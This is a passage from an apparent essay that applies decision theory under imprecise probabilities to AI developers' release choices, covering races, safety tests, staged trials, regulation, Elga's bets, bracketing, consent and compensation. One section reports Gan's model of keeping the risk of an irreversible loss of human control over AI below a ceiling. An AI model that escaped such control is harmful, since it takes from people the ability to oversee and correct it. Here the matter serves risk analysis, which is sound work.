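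Monitoring alone may not be enough. In Tan's analysis, reliable monitoring reduces the pressure to race while both sides are far from deployment, because each can see that it has time. Near the end it could increase that pressure, since a player who sees its rival about to win may deploy an unsafe system to get in first. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the gains. With the invented figures above and D at 900, guaranteeing the follower about 48% of the value would raise the racing threshold from 10 to the social planner's 210. Tan also proposes that developers post a large deposit before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate. Full deterrence would require a deposit of 2D. Tan admits that nobody could pay this if D were the cost of a global catastrophe, but a smaller deposit would still have some effect.

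A more serious objection is that the developer's presence in the race may have raised q, the rival's chance of harm. The rival example assumes that the developer has no effect on q. In Tan's model, the chance that a system is safe after t years of safety research is 1 − e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which researchers learn. If λ is 0.5 a year, a developer that takes four years has a 14% chance of deploying an unsafe system. If competition makes it deploy after two years, the chance is 37%.

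This can make joining a race a mistake even when every later step is correct. In the case of linked risks, the rival's system is always five percentage points more likely to cause harm than the developer's, and releasing is better than holding back by 5 on every probability. Suppose that if the developer had never entered the field, the rival would have taken longer and its chance of harm would have been six percentage points lower. The rival's system would then have been one percentage point less likely to cause harm than the developer's is now. Entering and then releasing is therefore worse than never entering, by 1 on every probability. Holding back at the last moment would still be worse than releasing, because by then the rival is already hurrying.

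Anthropic argues that a safety-minded company at the frontier might make rivals' systems safer by doing research on the most advanced systems, setting an example and pressing for regulation. If these effects lowered q by more than the extra competition raised it, joining would be justified. But a company that relaxes its commitments because of its competitors also gives them a reason to relax theirs, which could undo some of the good its example does. Nobody has good estimates of the size of any of these effects. A developer may therefore have clear evidence that releasing is better than leaving the field to a particular rival, and still not know whether its decision to compete has made the world safer or more dangerous.

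## Testing, learning and releasing in stages

Before they commit, developers can often gather more evidence by testing a system, waiting, or releasing it to a few people. The evidence can settle their choice even if nobody ever finds out whether the chance of harm was 2% or 20%.

### A test that settles the choice

Suppose a test costs 0.5, catches 80% of harmful systems and never raises a false alarm. The developer plans to hold back if the test raises an alarm and to release fully if it doesn't. A harmless system always passes and brings +10. A harmful one slips through one time in five and then does 90 of harm, so the plan is worth

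10 × (1 − p) − 90 × 0.2 × p − 0.5 = 9.5 − 28p

| Plan | Expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release fully at once | 10 − 100p | +8 | −10 |
| Limited release at once | 4 − 15p | +3.7 | +1.0 |
| Hold back | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test that catches 80%, then release if clean | 9.5 − 28p | +8.9 | +3.9 |
| Test that catches 20%, then release if clean | 9.5 − 82p | +7.9 | −6.9 |

With the better test, testing first beats all three untested options at every p from 0.02 to 0.20. It is therefore the best option under maximality, Gamma-maximin and any best guess in that range.

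The weaker test doesn't help in either case. At 20%, the plan has an expected value of −6.9, which is worse than holding back. At 2%, it is slightly worse than releasing at once, because the test loses more value than it saves.

The difference lies in how much a clean result shows. The updated chance of harm is

p × share missed ÷ (1 − p + p × share missed)

If p was 0.20, a clean result from the better test lowers it to 0.04 ÷ 0.84, or about 0.048. That is below 0.071, the point at which full release becomes better than limited release. A clean result from the weaker test lowers it only to 0.16 ÷ 0.96, or about 0.167, so a developer who took the pessimistic team's view should still limit the release.

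A developer who doesn't know how good the test is faces a second source of ambiguity. The plan beats holding back at every p in the range only if the test catches at least 58% of harmful systems, and it beats limited release at every p only if the test catches at least 64%. Evidence about the test may be more useful than further argument about p. The developer could try the test on systems deliberately made harmful, though the test might still miss faults that nobody thought to plant.

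The calculation also assumes that the developer obeys every alarm. If managers overrule half the alarms, the better test stops only 40% of harmful systems, and the plan's value at p = 0.20 falls from +3.9 to −3.3.

### Waiting, and learning by use

Waiting can also bring evidence. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied irreversible decisions, such as developing a natural area that could not be restored. They showed that if better information is expected, an irreversible project has to do more than break even, because going ahead gives up the chance to use that information. The benefit of being able to act on later evidence is the *option value* of waiting.

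Suppose that a full release does a tenth of its total good or harm in its first year, and that by the end of that year everyone will know whether systems of this kind are harmful.

| Plan | Expected value | At p = 0.02 | At p = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, with no way to withdraw | 10 − 100p | +8 | −10 |
| Wait a year, then release if harmless | 9 − 9p | +8.8 | +7.2 |
| Release now, and withdraw after a year if harmful | 10 − 19p | +9.6 | +6.2 |

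At p = 0.05, waiting a year and using the evidence to decide whether to release is worth +8.55, compared with +5 for an irreversible release now and +4.5 for waiting a year and then releasing regardless. The option value of waiting is the difference between the two waiting policies, which is 4.05. An irreversible release now breaks even at p = 10%, but when waiting is possible, it is the better choice only if p is below about 1.1%.

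If the developer can withdraw the system, the case for waiting is much weaker. Releasing now is then better than waiting only when p is below 10%, so the choice is ambiguous again. The table also assumes that the evidence arrives whether or not anyone uses the system. If people can learn about the harms only through use, waiting a year produces no evidence, and releasing now with the option to withdraw is better than both waiting and holding back for every p in the range.

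Two economic models from 2024 differ on this last point, as Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) explain in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assume that society learns about the risk of disaster as time passes, however much it uses AI, which is a reason to delay adoption and make it gradual. Joshua Gans assumes that society learns about the risk by adopting AI, and finds that this can justify faster adoption if adoption is reversible.

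Developers often make the second assumption. In an interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted that AI's risks were real but said that "the only way to appropriately address them is to ship product and learn". This is a good argument if the harms show up early, while they are still small, and the developer can then withdraw the system. It fails for a system that could do most of its damage in the first year. It also fails if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone can keep a copy.

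Greater uncertainty can make both waiting and small trials more attractive. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can adopt AI now, run a pilot, or wait to see how far the technology advances. Suppose, with invented figures, that adoption costs 9 and will be worth either 8 or 12, with equal chances. Adopting now gains 1 on average. A firm that waits adopts only if the value is 12, so it gains 3 half the time, or 1.5 on average. If the possible values are instead 5 and 15, adopting now still gains 1 on average, but waiting gains 3. A pilot also lets the firm decide later, and it is better than waiting if what the firm learns is worth more than the pilot costs.

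Tewari, who works at a venture capital firm, considers only the adopting firm's profits and assumes the firm has a single probability distribution. The same reasoning applies to harm to others as long as the developer counts that harm in full. But a developer with a set of probabilities may still be unable to say whether the evidence is worth waiting for, as in the comparison between waiting and a release it can withdraw.

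### Trial release before approval

Guerreiro and colleagues ask what a regulator should do when developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and nobody can check what they believe. Their model has one developer, many households and two periods. Each household that uses the system benefits from it but also imposes a small harm on everybody. In the first period, the developer can release the system to some or all households, and the results may reveal how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer can expand the release or withdraw it.

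The best policy has two stages. If the expected benefit to each user is at least as large as the expected harm that user imposes on everyone, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it allows only a trial, and later approves or withdraws the system depending on the results. The ideal number of trial users is

κ × (α × Λ × N ÷ κ)^(1 ÷ (1 − α))

up to a maximum of κ, the number that would make the trial certain to be informative. N is the population. α is between 0 and 1, and a low α means that the first few users provide most of the information. Λ compares the expected later gain from an informed decision with the expected net harm from each trial user.

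For example, if the population is 100 million, κ is 10 million, α is 0.5 and Λ is 0.05, the ideal trial has 625,000 users and a 25% chance of revealing how harmful the system is. If Λ doubles, the ideal trial has four times as many users and a 50% chance.

Taxing harm, which economists usually recommend, doesn't work well here. If the regulator charges developers for the damage they cause, an optimistic developer expects a small bill and releases too readily. If the regulator adjusts the tax in advance to each developer's beliefs, developers will pretend to be pessimistic to pay less. A limit on the number of users avoids both problems because the regulator can set it using only its own beliefs.

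The model gives the regulator a single probability distribution and finds the best policy under it. A regulator that couldn't choose between 2% and 20% might not know whether to require a trial at all. The model also assumes that harm grows in proportion to the number of users, which makes a small trial fairly safe. This assumption suits misinformation and fraud better than biological weapons, where one user could cause a disaster. Small trials also tend to miss rare harms. If one user in a million would cause a disaster, a trial with 10,000 users has about a 1% chance of including such a person.

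The model's rule for releases that nobody can reverse is to permit those with a positive expected net effect and forbid the rest, without any trial. This rule depends on giving the second period no weight, so that nobody benefits from what a trial would reveal. It therefore doesn't show that trials are useless before a large irreversible release.

### How much safety a delay buys

Delay can also give researchers time to make a system safer, but nobody knows how much safer each month of research makes it. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks when a regulator can still promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to limit the delay. Catastrophe here means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In Gan's model, an AI company divides a growing supply of computing power among its customers, research to make its systems more capable,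 and safety research.

The numbers come mainly from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, a company needs 18 months to get from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms the best experts at almost all mental work. The regulator allows another 12 months, because a longer delay might let a rival catch up. Without new safety research, the final model's monthly risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, which is close to 1%. The company must therefore halve the risk about 5.8 times. At the estimated rate of progress, this would take at least 17.2 of the 30 available months, even if the company used all its computing power for safety. If safety research is less than about 57% as productive as estimated (17.2 ÷ 30), no policy can keep both promises.

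Gan also describes a policy that can keep them if productivity is about 21% above that minimum. The company first puts all its computing power into safety, then develops its models along the original path. Because computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late can follow the same path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, which leaves more for safety. At the lowest productivity that allows this, a version of the policy reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 8%. Customers lose all of the value of AI services over the first two years, and 13% of it over five years.

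The 75% is far higher than the median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, so the size of the benefit depends on a pessimistic starting point. The method is still useful to someone who cannot settle on a single probability. A promise is guaranteed only if it holds at every productivity the regulator can't rule out, so evidence that raises the lowest plausible productivity is especially valuable. Gan also cites Koh and Sanguanmoo, who take a similar approach and find that if nobody knows how society will learn about a technology's dangers, a speed limit that adapts to the evidence gives the best worst-case guarantee.

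### Keeping the option to regulate

Governments can preserve options too. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose that governments avoid heavy regulation of AI for now, but spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate it well later. Preparing means hiring experts, securing access to information about AI systems, and creating flexible legal powers. They assume that AI could transform society within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that governments will eventually have to oversee it, and that building the capacity to do so takes years.

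Winter and Bullock think such spending would be worthwhile even if it had a 95% chance of being wasted, because so much is at stake. They reject strict precautionary rules, partly because governments predict technology badly and find regulations hard to undo. When nobody can tell whether the benefits of transformative AI outweigh the risks, they rely on the rough rule that new technologies have usually done more good than harm.

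The case for building capacity is strong, because it helps whether or not AI turns out to be dangerous. The case for leaving AI unrestricted in the meantime is weaker. Waiting keeps open the option to regulate later, but an irreversible release removes other options. Being ready to act helps a government only if the danger becomes clear before most of the damage is done.

### Elga's two bets

Decisions spread over time also create difficulties for people whose beliefs are sets of probabilities. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that such people have no acceptable way to choose. Someone who cares only about money hears that two bets on a proposition, such as rain tomorrow, are coming one after the other:

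- Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't.
- Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't.

Taking both guarantees $5. Someone with a single probability of rain will always take at least one of them, because bet A has a positive expected value if that probability is below 60%, and bet B does if it is above 40%. But if the person's probabilities run from 10% to 80%, the expected value of bet A runs from −$5 to +$12.50 and that of bet B from −$7.50 to +$10. Maximality and E-admissibility then permit the person to refuse each bet when it is offered, and so end up with nothing. Elga thinks that no perfectly rational person would refuse both, and concludes that perfectly rational people have single probabilities.

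A developer could make the same mistake. Suppose its board votes on full release this week and on a protective programme next week. The programme costs 5. If systems of this kind are harmful, it is worth 100 whether or not the developer releases its own system.

| Choice | If harmless | If harmful | Expected value for p from 0.02 to 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release only | +10 | −90 | −10 to +8 |
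| Protective programme only | −5 | +95 | −3 to +15 |
| Both | +5 | +5 | +5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximality permits the board to turn down the release and then the programme, even though accepting both would have been better by 5 than rejecting both, whatever the truth about the system.

One reply is to plan the whole sequence in advance. If the board compares the four combinations in a single vote, "both" is better than "neither" under every probability, so maximality rules out "neither".

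Elga objects that a plan can't change what is rational later on. Someone might consider bet B after refusing bet A, or without ever having been offered bet A. The possible gains and losses from that point on are the same in both cases, so it is hard to see why refusing bet B should be irrational in only one of them. Elga makes the same objection to the idea that a sequence of choices can be irrational even if each choice is rational. A third idea, that refusing bet A should narrow the person's range of probabilities so that they then accept bet B, faces the problem that refusing a bet provides no evidence about the weather.

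The objection to planning is stronger for Elga's gambler than for a developer. The gambler cares only about future money, while a board also has to answer to other people for the combined result of its decisions, and those people could reasonably ask why it gave up a guaranteed gain. Elga's example also assumes that the person knows both bets are coming, and a board that knows this about its own decisions can put both proposals to one vote. Planning helps less when the second decision is unexpected.

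Another reply is to use Gamma-maximin and think ahead. If the board had approved the release, it would approve the programme too, because the lowest expected value is +5 with the programme and −10 without it. If it had rejected the release, it would also reject the programme, because the lowest expected value is −3 with the programme and 0 without it. The first vote is therefore a choice between +5 and 0, so the board approves both the release and the programme. Elga (2012) concedes in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* that Gamma-maximin escapes the argument in this way.

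Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, doubts that people with a range of probabilities can predict their own later choices. Someone forced to say whether a large jar holds at least 150 sweets may answer on a whim, and could easily have answered differently. The same is true of bets within a person's range of probabilities, so the person can't count on their later self to follow a rule. A board whose members may change has the same problem, but can reduce it by signing a contract for the programme when it approves the release.

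Others dispute Elga's standard of rationality. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, points out that Elga asks readers to agree that refusing both bets is irrational but doesn't argue for it. Chandler also proves that at least one rule for sets of probabilities satisfies a slightly weaker requirement. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also find Elga's assumptions too strong.

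Vasco Grilo (2026), in a post also called *Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, gives Elga's conclusion as a reason not to worry about DiGiovanni's argument from unawareness. But even if Elga is right, his argument doesn't determine which single probability a developer should use. Elga allows that the same evidence might permit several different ones, so one developer might use 2% and release fully while another used 20% and limited the release, and both choices would be consistent with his argument.

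### When learning widens the range

Evidence can widen a person's range of probabilities as well as narrow it. Philosophers call this widening *dilation*. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) describes two urns, X and Y, that hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how they are divided between the urns. A fair coin decides which urn someone will draw from. The chance of drawing black is exactly one half, because the urns hold equal numbers of marbles and half of all the marbles are black. But once the person learns which urn the draw will be from, the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, whichever urn it is.

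In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a theorem showing that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision for someone with a single probability assignment. A person who learns something before deciding can pick the best option for each possible finding, and can ignore the finding if it doesn't help. The theorem doesn't hold for every rule for making decisions with a set of probability assignments.

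Suppose a bet wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white. Someone who uses Gamma-maximin and doesn't know which urn the marble comes from expects to gain 1, so they take the bet. Once they learn which urn it is, their expected gain ranges from −1 to 3, so they refuse the bet and get 0. If they foresee this, they will pay up to 1 to avoid finding out.

A developer could face the same problem with an audit. Suppose records show that exactly 6% of systems like this one are harmful. Half of the systems used one training dataset and half used another, but nobody knows how many of the harmful ones used each. The chance of harm could be anything from 0 to 12% with either dataset, as long as the two chances add up to 12%. A free audit would reveal which dataset this system used.

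| | Full release | Limited release | Choice under Gamma-maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit: expected value at 6% | +4.0 | +3.1 | Full release |
| After the audit: lowest expected value from 0 to 12% | −2.0 | +2.2 | Limited release |

The developer will limit the release whichever dataset the audit finds. Before the audit, it knows that a limited release is worth 3.1 on average and a full release 4.0. It would therefore give up as much as 0.9 in value to prevent a free audit of its own system. Few of the people exposed to the harm would accept preventing the audit as a form of caution.

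Each member of the board might still want the audit if they could make the later decision alone. A member who was sure that all the danger came from the first dataset would limit the release if the audit found the first dataset, for +2.2, and release fully if it found the second, for +10. The average is +6.1, well above +4.0. A member who was sure the danger came from the second dataset would get the same average. The audit looks harmful only because the board knows it will settle its disagreement by looking at the worst case.

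The developer could avoid this by committing before the audit to a full release, whatever the audit finds. The audit would then do neither harm nor good. Kikuti, Cozman and Shirota Filho's *Sequential decision making with partially ordered preferences* (2010) distinguishes people who commit to a whole plan from people who choose again at each step. The two approaches agree when a person has a single best guess, but under Gamma-maximin a person may later reject steps that were part of their own best plan. To keep its commitment, the developer would have to release fully even though limited release had become the better choice by its own rule.

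Maximality does better, but it permits both full and limited release after the audit, so the developer can't predict which it will choose. Bradley and Steele prove that maximality always permits a person to accept free evidence, though it sometimes also permits paying to avoid it. They think no plausible rule for sets of probabilities can do better. Rules like Gamma-maximin, which rank every option but give up independence, sometimes require people to pay to stay ignorant.

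Evidence can widen the range without making a decision harder. Suppose the developer knows that p is exactly 0.05 and runs a safety test that catches somewhere between 20% and 80% of harmful systems, again with no false alarms. After a clean result, the chance of harm is between about 1% and 4%. Every value in that range is below the original 5%, and full release is the best option at all of them.

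## What can decide when both options are permitted

If the developer in the release example can only release fully or hold back, maximality permits both. The developer still has to choose, and more argument about the total effect will not help once there is no further evidence about p. Other reasons could count, such as how the effects are spread across people, whether the developer could defend the choice to them, and whether they agreed to it.

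### Bracketing: deciding by the clear effects

Suppose that, compared with holding back, a release would benefit its users by between 2 and 4 and affect later people by between −12 and +6. If any combination of these values is possible, the total effect lies between −10 and +10. Maximality permits both options, and Gamma-maximin favours holding back.

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory that favours release. *Bracketing* means setting aside the people for whom it is unclear whether the effect is good or bad, and deciding by the effects on everyone else. Here the developer would set aside the later people and release the technology, because the users gain at least 2 whichever probability is right.

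The theory is meant to explain why donors should prefer bednets to granting wishes, despite Mogensen's argument. In the paper's simplified version, buying bednets gives one child a benefit of 10, and granting a wish gives another child a benefit of 1. Future generations lose 100 if resources run out and gain 50 otherwise. The chance of running out is 30% if the donor grants the wish, but could be from 30% to 80% if the donor buys bednets. The wish then has an expected value of 6, and the bednets have one between −60 and +15. If the donor sets future generations aside, the bednets are better because they bring a benefit of 10 rather than 1.

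The paper has two versions of the theory. In *bottom-up* bracketing, the chooser checks each person separately, drops everyone for whom the comparison is ambiguous, and adds up the effects on the rest. In *top-down* bracketing, the chooser looks for the largest groups whose combined total gives a clear answer, and follows that answer if all such groups agree. The two versions can disagree, as in this example, where the chance of state 1 could be anything from 0 to 1:

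| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A in state 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A in state 2 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B in state 1 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B in state 2 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Person 1 is the only person for whom one option is clearly better, so bottom-up bracketing selects A, although B is better by 9 in total in either state. Top-down bracketing selects B because B is clearly better for the three people taken together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down version for this reason.

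However, the top-down version's choice can depend on how people are grouped. Suppose there is a fourth person with the same interests as the first, and one committee judges the effects on persons 1 and 2 while another judges the effects on persons 3 and 4. Each committee finds only one person with a clear interest, and both select A. A single committee for all four would select B, which is better by 8 in either state. Kollin and colleagues reply that persons 2 and 3 provide a strong reason for B when considered together, but not when considered apart. That explains the result, but two national regulators who each assessed their own citizens could still approve a technology that a joint regulator would reject.

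Regrouping can also leave both versions without an answer, even though the facts stay the same. Suppose that, in the first example, some of the later people would gain between 1 and 7 from new treatments and the others would lose between 1 and 13 from political instability. Their combined range is still −12 to +6. But every group now either clearly gains or clearly loses, so nobody drops out under the bottom-up version and the total is ambiguous again. Under the top-down version, the users and the treated people favour release, while the people harmed by instability favour holding back.

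The theory therefore needs a principled way to divide up the effects. The obvious way, by person, is difficult because a release affects who will be born, and it is hard to say how a release affects someone who would not exist without it. Kollin and colleagues suggest dividing the effects by regions of space and time instead. This avoids the difficulty, but it is odd for a moral decision to depend on how someone draws the regions.

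Bracketing also supports a risky release less strongly than the first example suggests. In the release example, suppose users receive the whole gain of 10 if the system is harmless, but share the loss of 90 with everyone else if it is harmful.

| Users' part of the loss | Effect of full release on users | Effect on everyone else | Result of bracketing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | +2.0 to +9.2 | −12.0 to −1.2 | No answer |
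| 45 | −1.0 to +8.9 | −9.0 to −0.9 | Hold back |

When users bear 45 of the loss, the effect on them is ambiguous and the developer sets them aside. The only people left are those who can lose but not gain, so bracketing favours holding back. Bracketing supports a release only if some people clearly gain and nobody clearly loses enough to block that conclusion. That may be true of a product whose only serious dangers lie in remote effects that could be good or bad. It is harder to argue that this is true of frontier AI, since a catastrophe in the next few decades would harm present users too.

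A deeper objection is that bracketing ignores how much is at stake for the people it sets aside. In the first example, it would favour release even if users gained only 0.002 and later people could still lose as much as 12. The small-improvement test suggests that this is a mistake, because a small bonus does not normally settle a comparison between incomparable options. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues similarly that when neither option is better for a person, that person's interests are not exactly balanced, so a small benefit to someone else need not decide the choice. Kollin and colleagues answer that this assumes what they deny. On their view, a person for whom the comparison is ambiguous provides no reason either way, so there is nothing for the small benefit to outweigh. They support this mainly by appealing to intuitions about cases like the bednets, but those intuitions are much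 weaker when the people set aside could suffer a disaster.

Both versions can also rank three options in a circle, with A above B, B above C and C above A, because each comparison leaves out different people. Kollin and colleagues show how to avoid accepting a series of trades that leaves everyone worse off. The chooser first discards any plan that includes a step worse on every probability, then uses bracketing only to choose among the remaining plans. Kollin and colleagues suspect this method may sometimes fail to recommend gathering useful information, which would be a serious fault for a developer deciding whether to run a safety test.

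### Convincing others, and not being proved wrong

Even a developer who finds bracketing persuasive may have to deal with people who don't. In *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010) distinguish two senses in which a choice can be rational. A choice is *objectively rational* if the person making it can convince others that it is right, and *subjectively rational* if others cannot convince that person that it is wrong. They liken being able to convince someone to having a proof from accepted facts.

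They show that, under certain axioms, one option is objectively at least as good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high on every probability in the set. This is the unanimity test behind maximality. It leaves many pairs of options unranked, but people still have to choose, so subjective rationality covers every pair. Two conditions link the two kinds of rationality:

- *Consistency*: if the person can prove that a is at least as good as b, they rank a at least as high as b.
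- *Caution*: if the person cannot prove that an uncertain option is at least as good as an option with a fixed result, they rank the fixed option at least as high.

Together with the other axioms, these conditions mean that the person's final choices follow Gamma-maximin, using the same set of probabilities. In the release example, limited release is worth at least +1.0 at every probability in the set, so the developer can prove that it is at least as good as a certain +1. Full release is worth −10 at p = 0.20, so the developer cannot prove that it is at least as good as a certain −9. Caution then requires the developer to rank a certain −9 at least as high as full release. Limited release is at least as good as a certain +1, so it must rank above full release. In effect, each option is scored by its lower expected value, which is the largest certain amount that the developer can prove it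 matches.

This result depends mainly on Caution, which Gilboa and colleagues accept is extreme. Without it, the final choices may follow Gamma-maximin with a smaller set of probabilities. If those choices also have to satisfy full independence, that set contains only one probability. The developer could then act on a best guess of 6% and release fully without contradicting anything it can prove. The unanimity test is therefore compatible with both Gamma-maximin and a best guess, and which one the developer follows depends on its attitude to what it cannot prove.

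Suppose again that limited release is impossible, so the developer must either release fully or hold back. Whichever it chooses, neither the developer nor someone who doubts the choice can convince the other. The developer can therefore adequately answer a charge of irrationality by saying "Nobody can prove us wrong", but this does not give anyone else a reason to accept the release.

What a developer can prove also depends on the audience. Gilboa and colleagues use "objective" to mean agreement between people, not truth, and note that even what counts as hard evidence partly depends on judgment. If the people exposed to the system take a 30% estimate seriously, the developer cannot convince them that even limited release is better than holding back.

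### Risk imposed on people who did not agree to it

When someone gambles with their own savings, it may be enough that the choice is not provably wrong. But releasing a technology puts other people at risk, and many philosophers think this requires further justification.

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi approaching a bridge that has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Releasing a frontier AI model differs in three ways. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the risk, the possible harm and the possible benefit are both far greater, and the company does not ask the people it puts at risk, whereas the driver asks the passengers. Häggström thinks all three differences call for more restraint from an AI company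 than from the driver. This is clearest for the third. The second supports restraint only if the possible harm has grown by more than the possible benefit.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson coined the term *Faust parameter* for the highest risk of extinction a person would accept in return for the potential benefits of advanced AI. His own figure is 2%, partly because AI might protect people from other threats to their survival. Häggström doesn't give a figure but thinks the present risk is well above any acceptable level. He also warns against applying such a figure to each release, because small risks add up over a series, as in Vredenburgh's example. With a 2% risk each, 35 independent releases would more likely than not lead to extinction.

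Häggström puts the burden of proof on developers, who should demonstrate before a release that the risk is small. This requires a case that can convince others, not just one they cannot refute. The standard is demanding under ambiguity. If the acceptable limit were 2%, every probability in the credal set would have to be 2% or lower, and a best guess of 1% would not be enough. The burden could reasonably be lighter for harms that are small or easy to reverse.

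Consent can make many risks acceptable. *Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, distinguishes actual consent, which would give everyone a veto over anything that puts them at risk, from hypothetical consent, which is what people would agree to under suitable conditions. Häggström accepts that individual vetoes would stop nearly all large projects, including ones that have made people much better off. But any weaker rule exposes some people to risks they have refused. He therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead!*, he says that building superintelligence should require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

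Hypothetical consent is easier to obtain, but a developer can too easily imagine that everyone would agree. A majority vote is harder to manipulate, but it does not protect a minority who bear most of the risk, and future people cannot take part. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, van de Poel (2015) suggests treating the introduction of a technology as an experiment on society, subject to the principles that govern research on human volunteers: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly. This approach suits ambiguous cases because it doesn't require predicting all the social effects in advance. However, people cannot withdraw from such an experiment as they could from a medical trial, since even those who never use an AI system must live in a world that contains it.

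**Compensation.** Suppose that in the release example all the gains go to users and all the losses to other people. The developer could also pay the people it puts at risk. Ferretti, in *The Injustice of Risk Imposition and ex ante Compensation*, contrasts paying in advance everyone who is exposed to a risk with paying only those who are later harmed, and defends payment in advance as a serious option.

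| | Expected gain to users | Expected loss to others |
|---|---|---|
| Full release at p = 0.02 | 9.8 | 1.8 |
| Full release at p = 0.20 | 8.0 | 18.0 |
| Limited release at p = 0.02 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| Limited release at p = 0.20 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

With limited release, users could compensate everyone else in advance and still be better off on every probability in the set, whereas with full release they could do so only if p is below 10%. Someone could accept this as a reason to prefer limited release without adopting Gamma-maximin.

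The calculation assumes that money can make up for the harm. *Compensation as Moral Repair and as Moral Justification for Risks* points out that harm often cannot be repaired, and argues that compensation should make up for the wrong done to people rather than the harm. After a catastrophe that killed everyone, there would be nobody to pay. Paying people in advance avoids that problem, but if they cannot refuse the payment, receiving it does not mean they have agreed to the risk.

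Who gains and who loses would matter less if those exposed could hold developers to account. In the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, experts assigned primary responsibility for addressing AI risks to the developers of general-purpose AI, who are not the people most vulnerable to those risks. Other dangerous industries use mandatory standards, enforcement and liability to make those responsible answer for the risks others face. Saeri and colleagues describe comparable mechanisms for AI as absent or in their early stages, which leaves vulnerable people with little recourse and developers under little pressure to act.

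### Whose probabilities should count?

If users believe the 2% estimate and everyone else believes 20%, they will disagree about how much compensation would be fair. For full release, users would think 1.8 was enough, but the others would ask for 18, which is more than the entire gain. For limited release, the others would ask for 2.2 and users would expect to gain 3.9, so the two sides could reach a deal without settling who is right.

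Where no such deal exists, using the developer's own probabilities is the least defensible choice. The developer usually knows the system best, but it also profits from the release, and the people exposed can't check whether its optimism is honest. Using the highest estimate of harm that anyone holds would give the most frightened person a veto. A reasonable middle course is to have people without a stake in the release apply the same test to high and low estimates. Exposed people's worries then widen the credal set only when they have good reasons for them.

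According to a research project described by Stockholm University, the strength of a person's right not to be exposed to a risk should depend on their attitude to risk, because that attitude shows how much they value what the right protects. On this view, two people who agree that p is 5% could have claims of different strength against the same release. A developer cannot tailor a release to each person and so would still need a rule for the whole group, such as Buchak's proposal to use the most cautious reasonable attitude.

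Agreement among the people exposed to a technology does not settle whether to develop it if they agree only because they hold contradictory beliefs. Suppose the technology will bring one of two regions a gain of 5 and the other a loss of 8, and each region thinks it has an 80% chance of gaining. Each expects to gain 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so both vote in favour, although the combined result is certain to be −3. Consent carries much more weight when people have compared their evidence first, so Häggström's demand for informed voters matters as much as the vote.

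### People also lose if a developer holds back

Holding back can harm people who never agreed to it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and that superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. If it could prevent all of them from the start, about 62 million people, or roughly 0.76% of the world's population, would die for each year it was delayed. If we count only the deaths of people alive now, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points to be worthwhile.

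Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill, poor or miserable have more reason to want AI launched early than people who are young and comfortable. Many theories of justice give extra weight to the worst off, which would therefore favour launching sooner. If everyone could veto both release and delay, neither would be allowed. A rule that requires consent only for release treats the present situation as the default, and a patient dying of a disease that AI might cure has no reason to accept that default as neutral.

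Häggström objects in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He expects that most ordinary people would think it absurd to accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse for the prospect of living to 1,000. That is a guess, but Bostrom also doubts that many people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to risky surgery also leaves out that patients decide for themselves. It would be wrong for a surgeon to operate on someone without asking, even if the odds were good.

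The reply that holding back also causes losses shows that delay needs a justification too, but not that a developer may decide for everyone. It is strongest when the benefits are close and well supported, such as a drug that a system has already helped to design. It is weaker when the benefits are as speculative as the harms, because the people who would lose from delay are then as hard to identify as the people who would lose from release. A developer who takes both groups seriously has a reason to look for ways to give patients some of the benefit without exposing everyone else to the full risk, such as letting medical researchers use a system before the public can.

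## How AI companies decide on release, judged by the three rules

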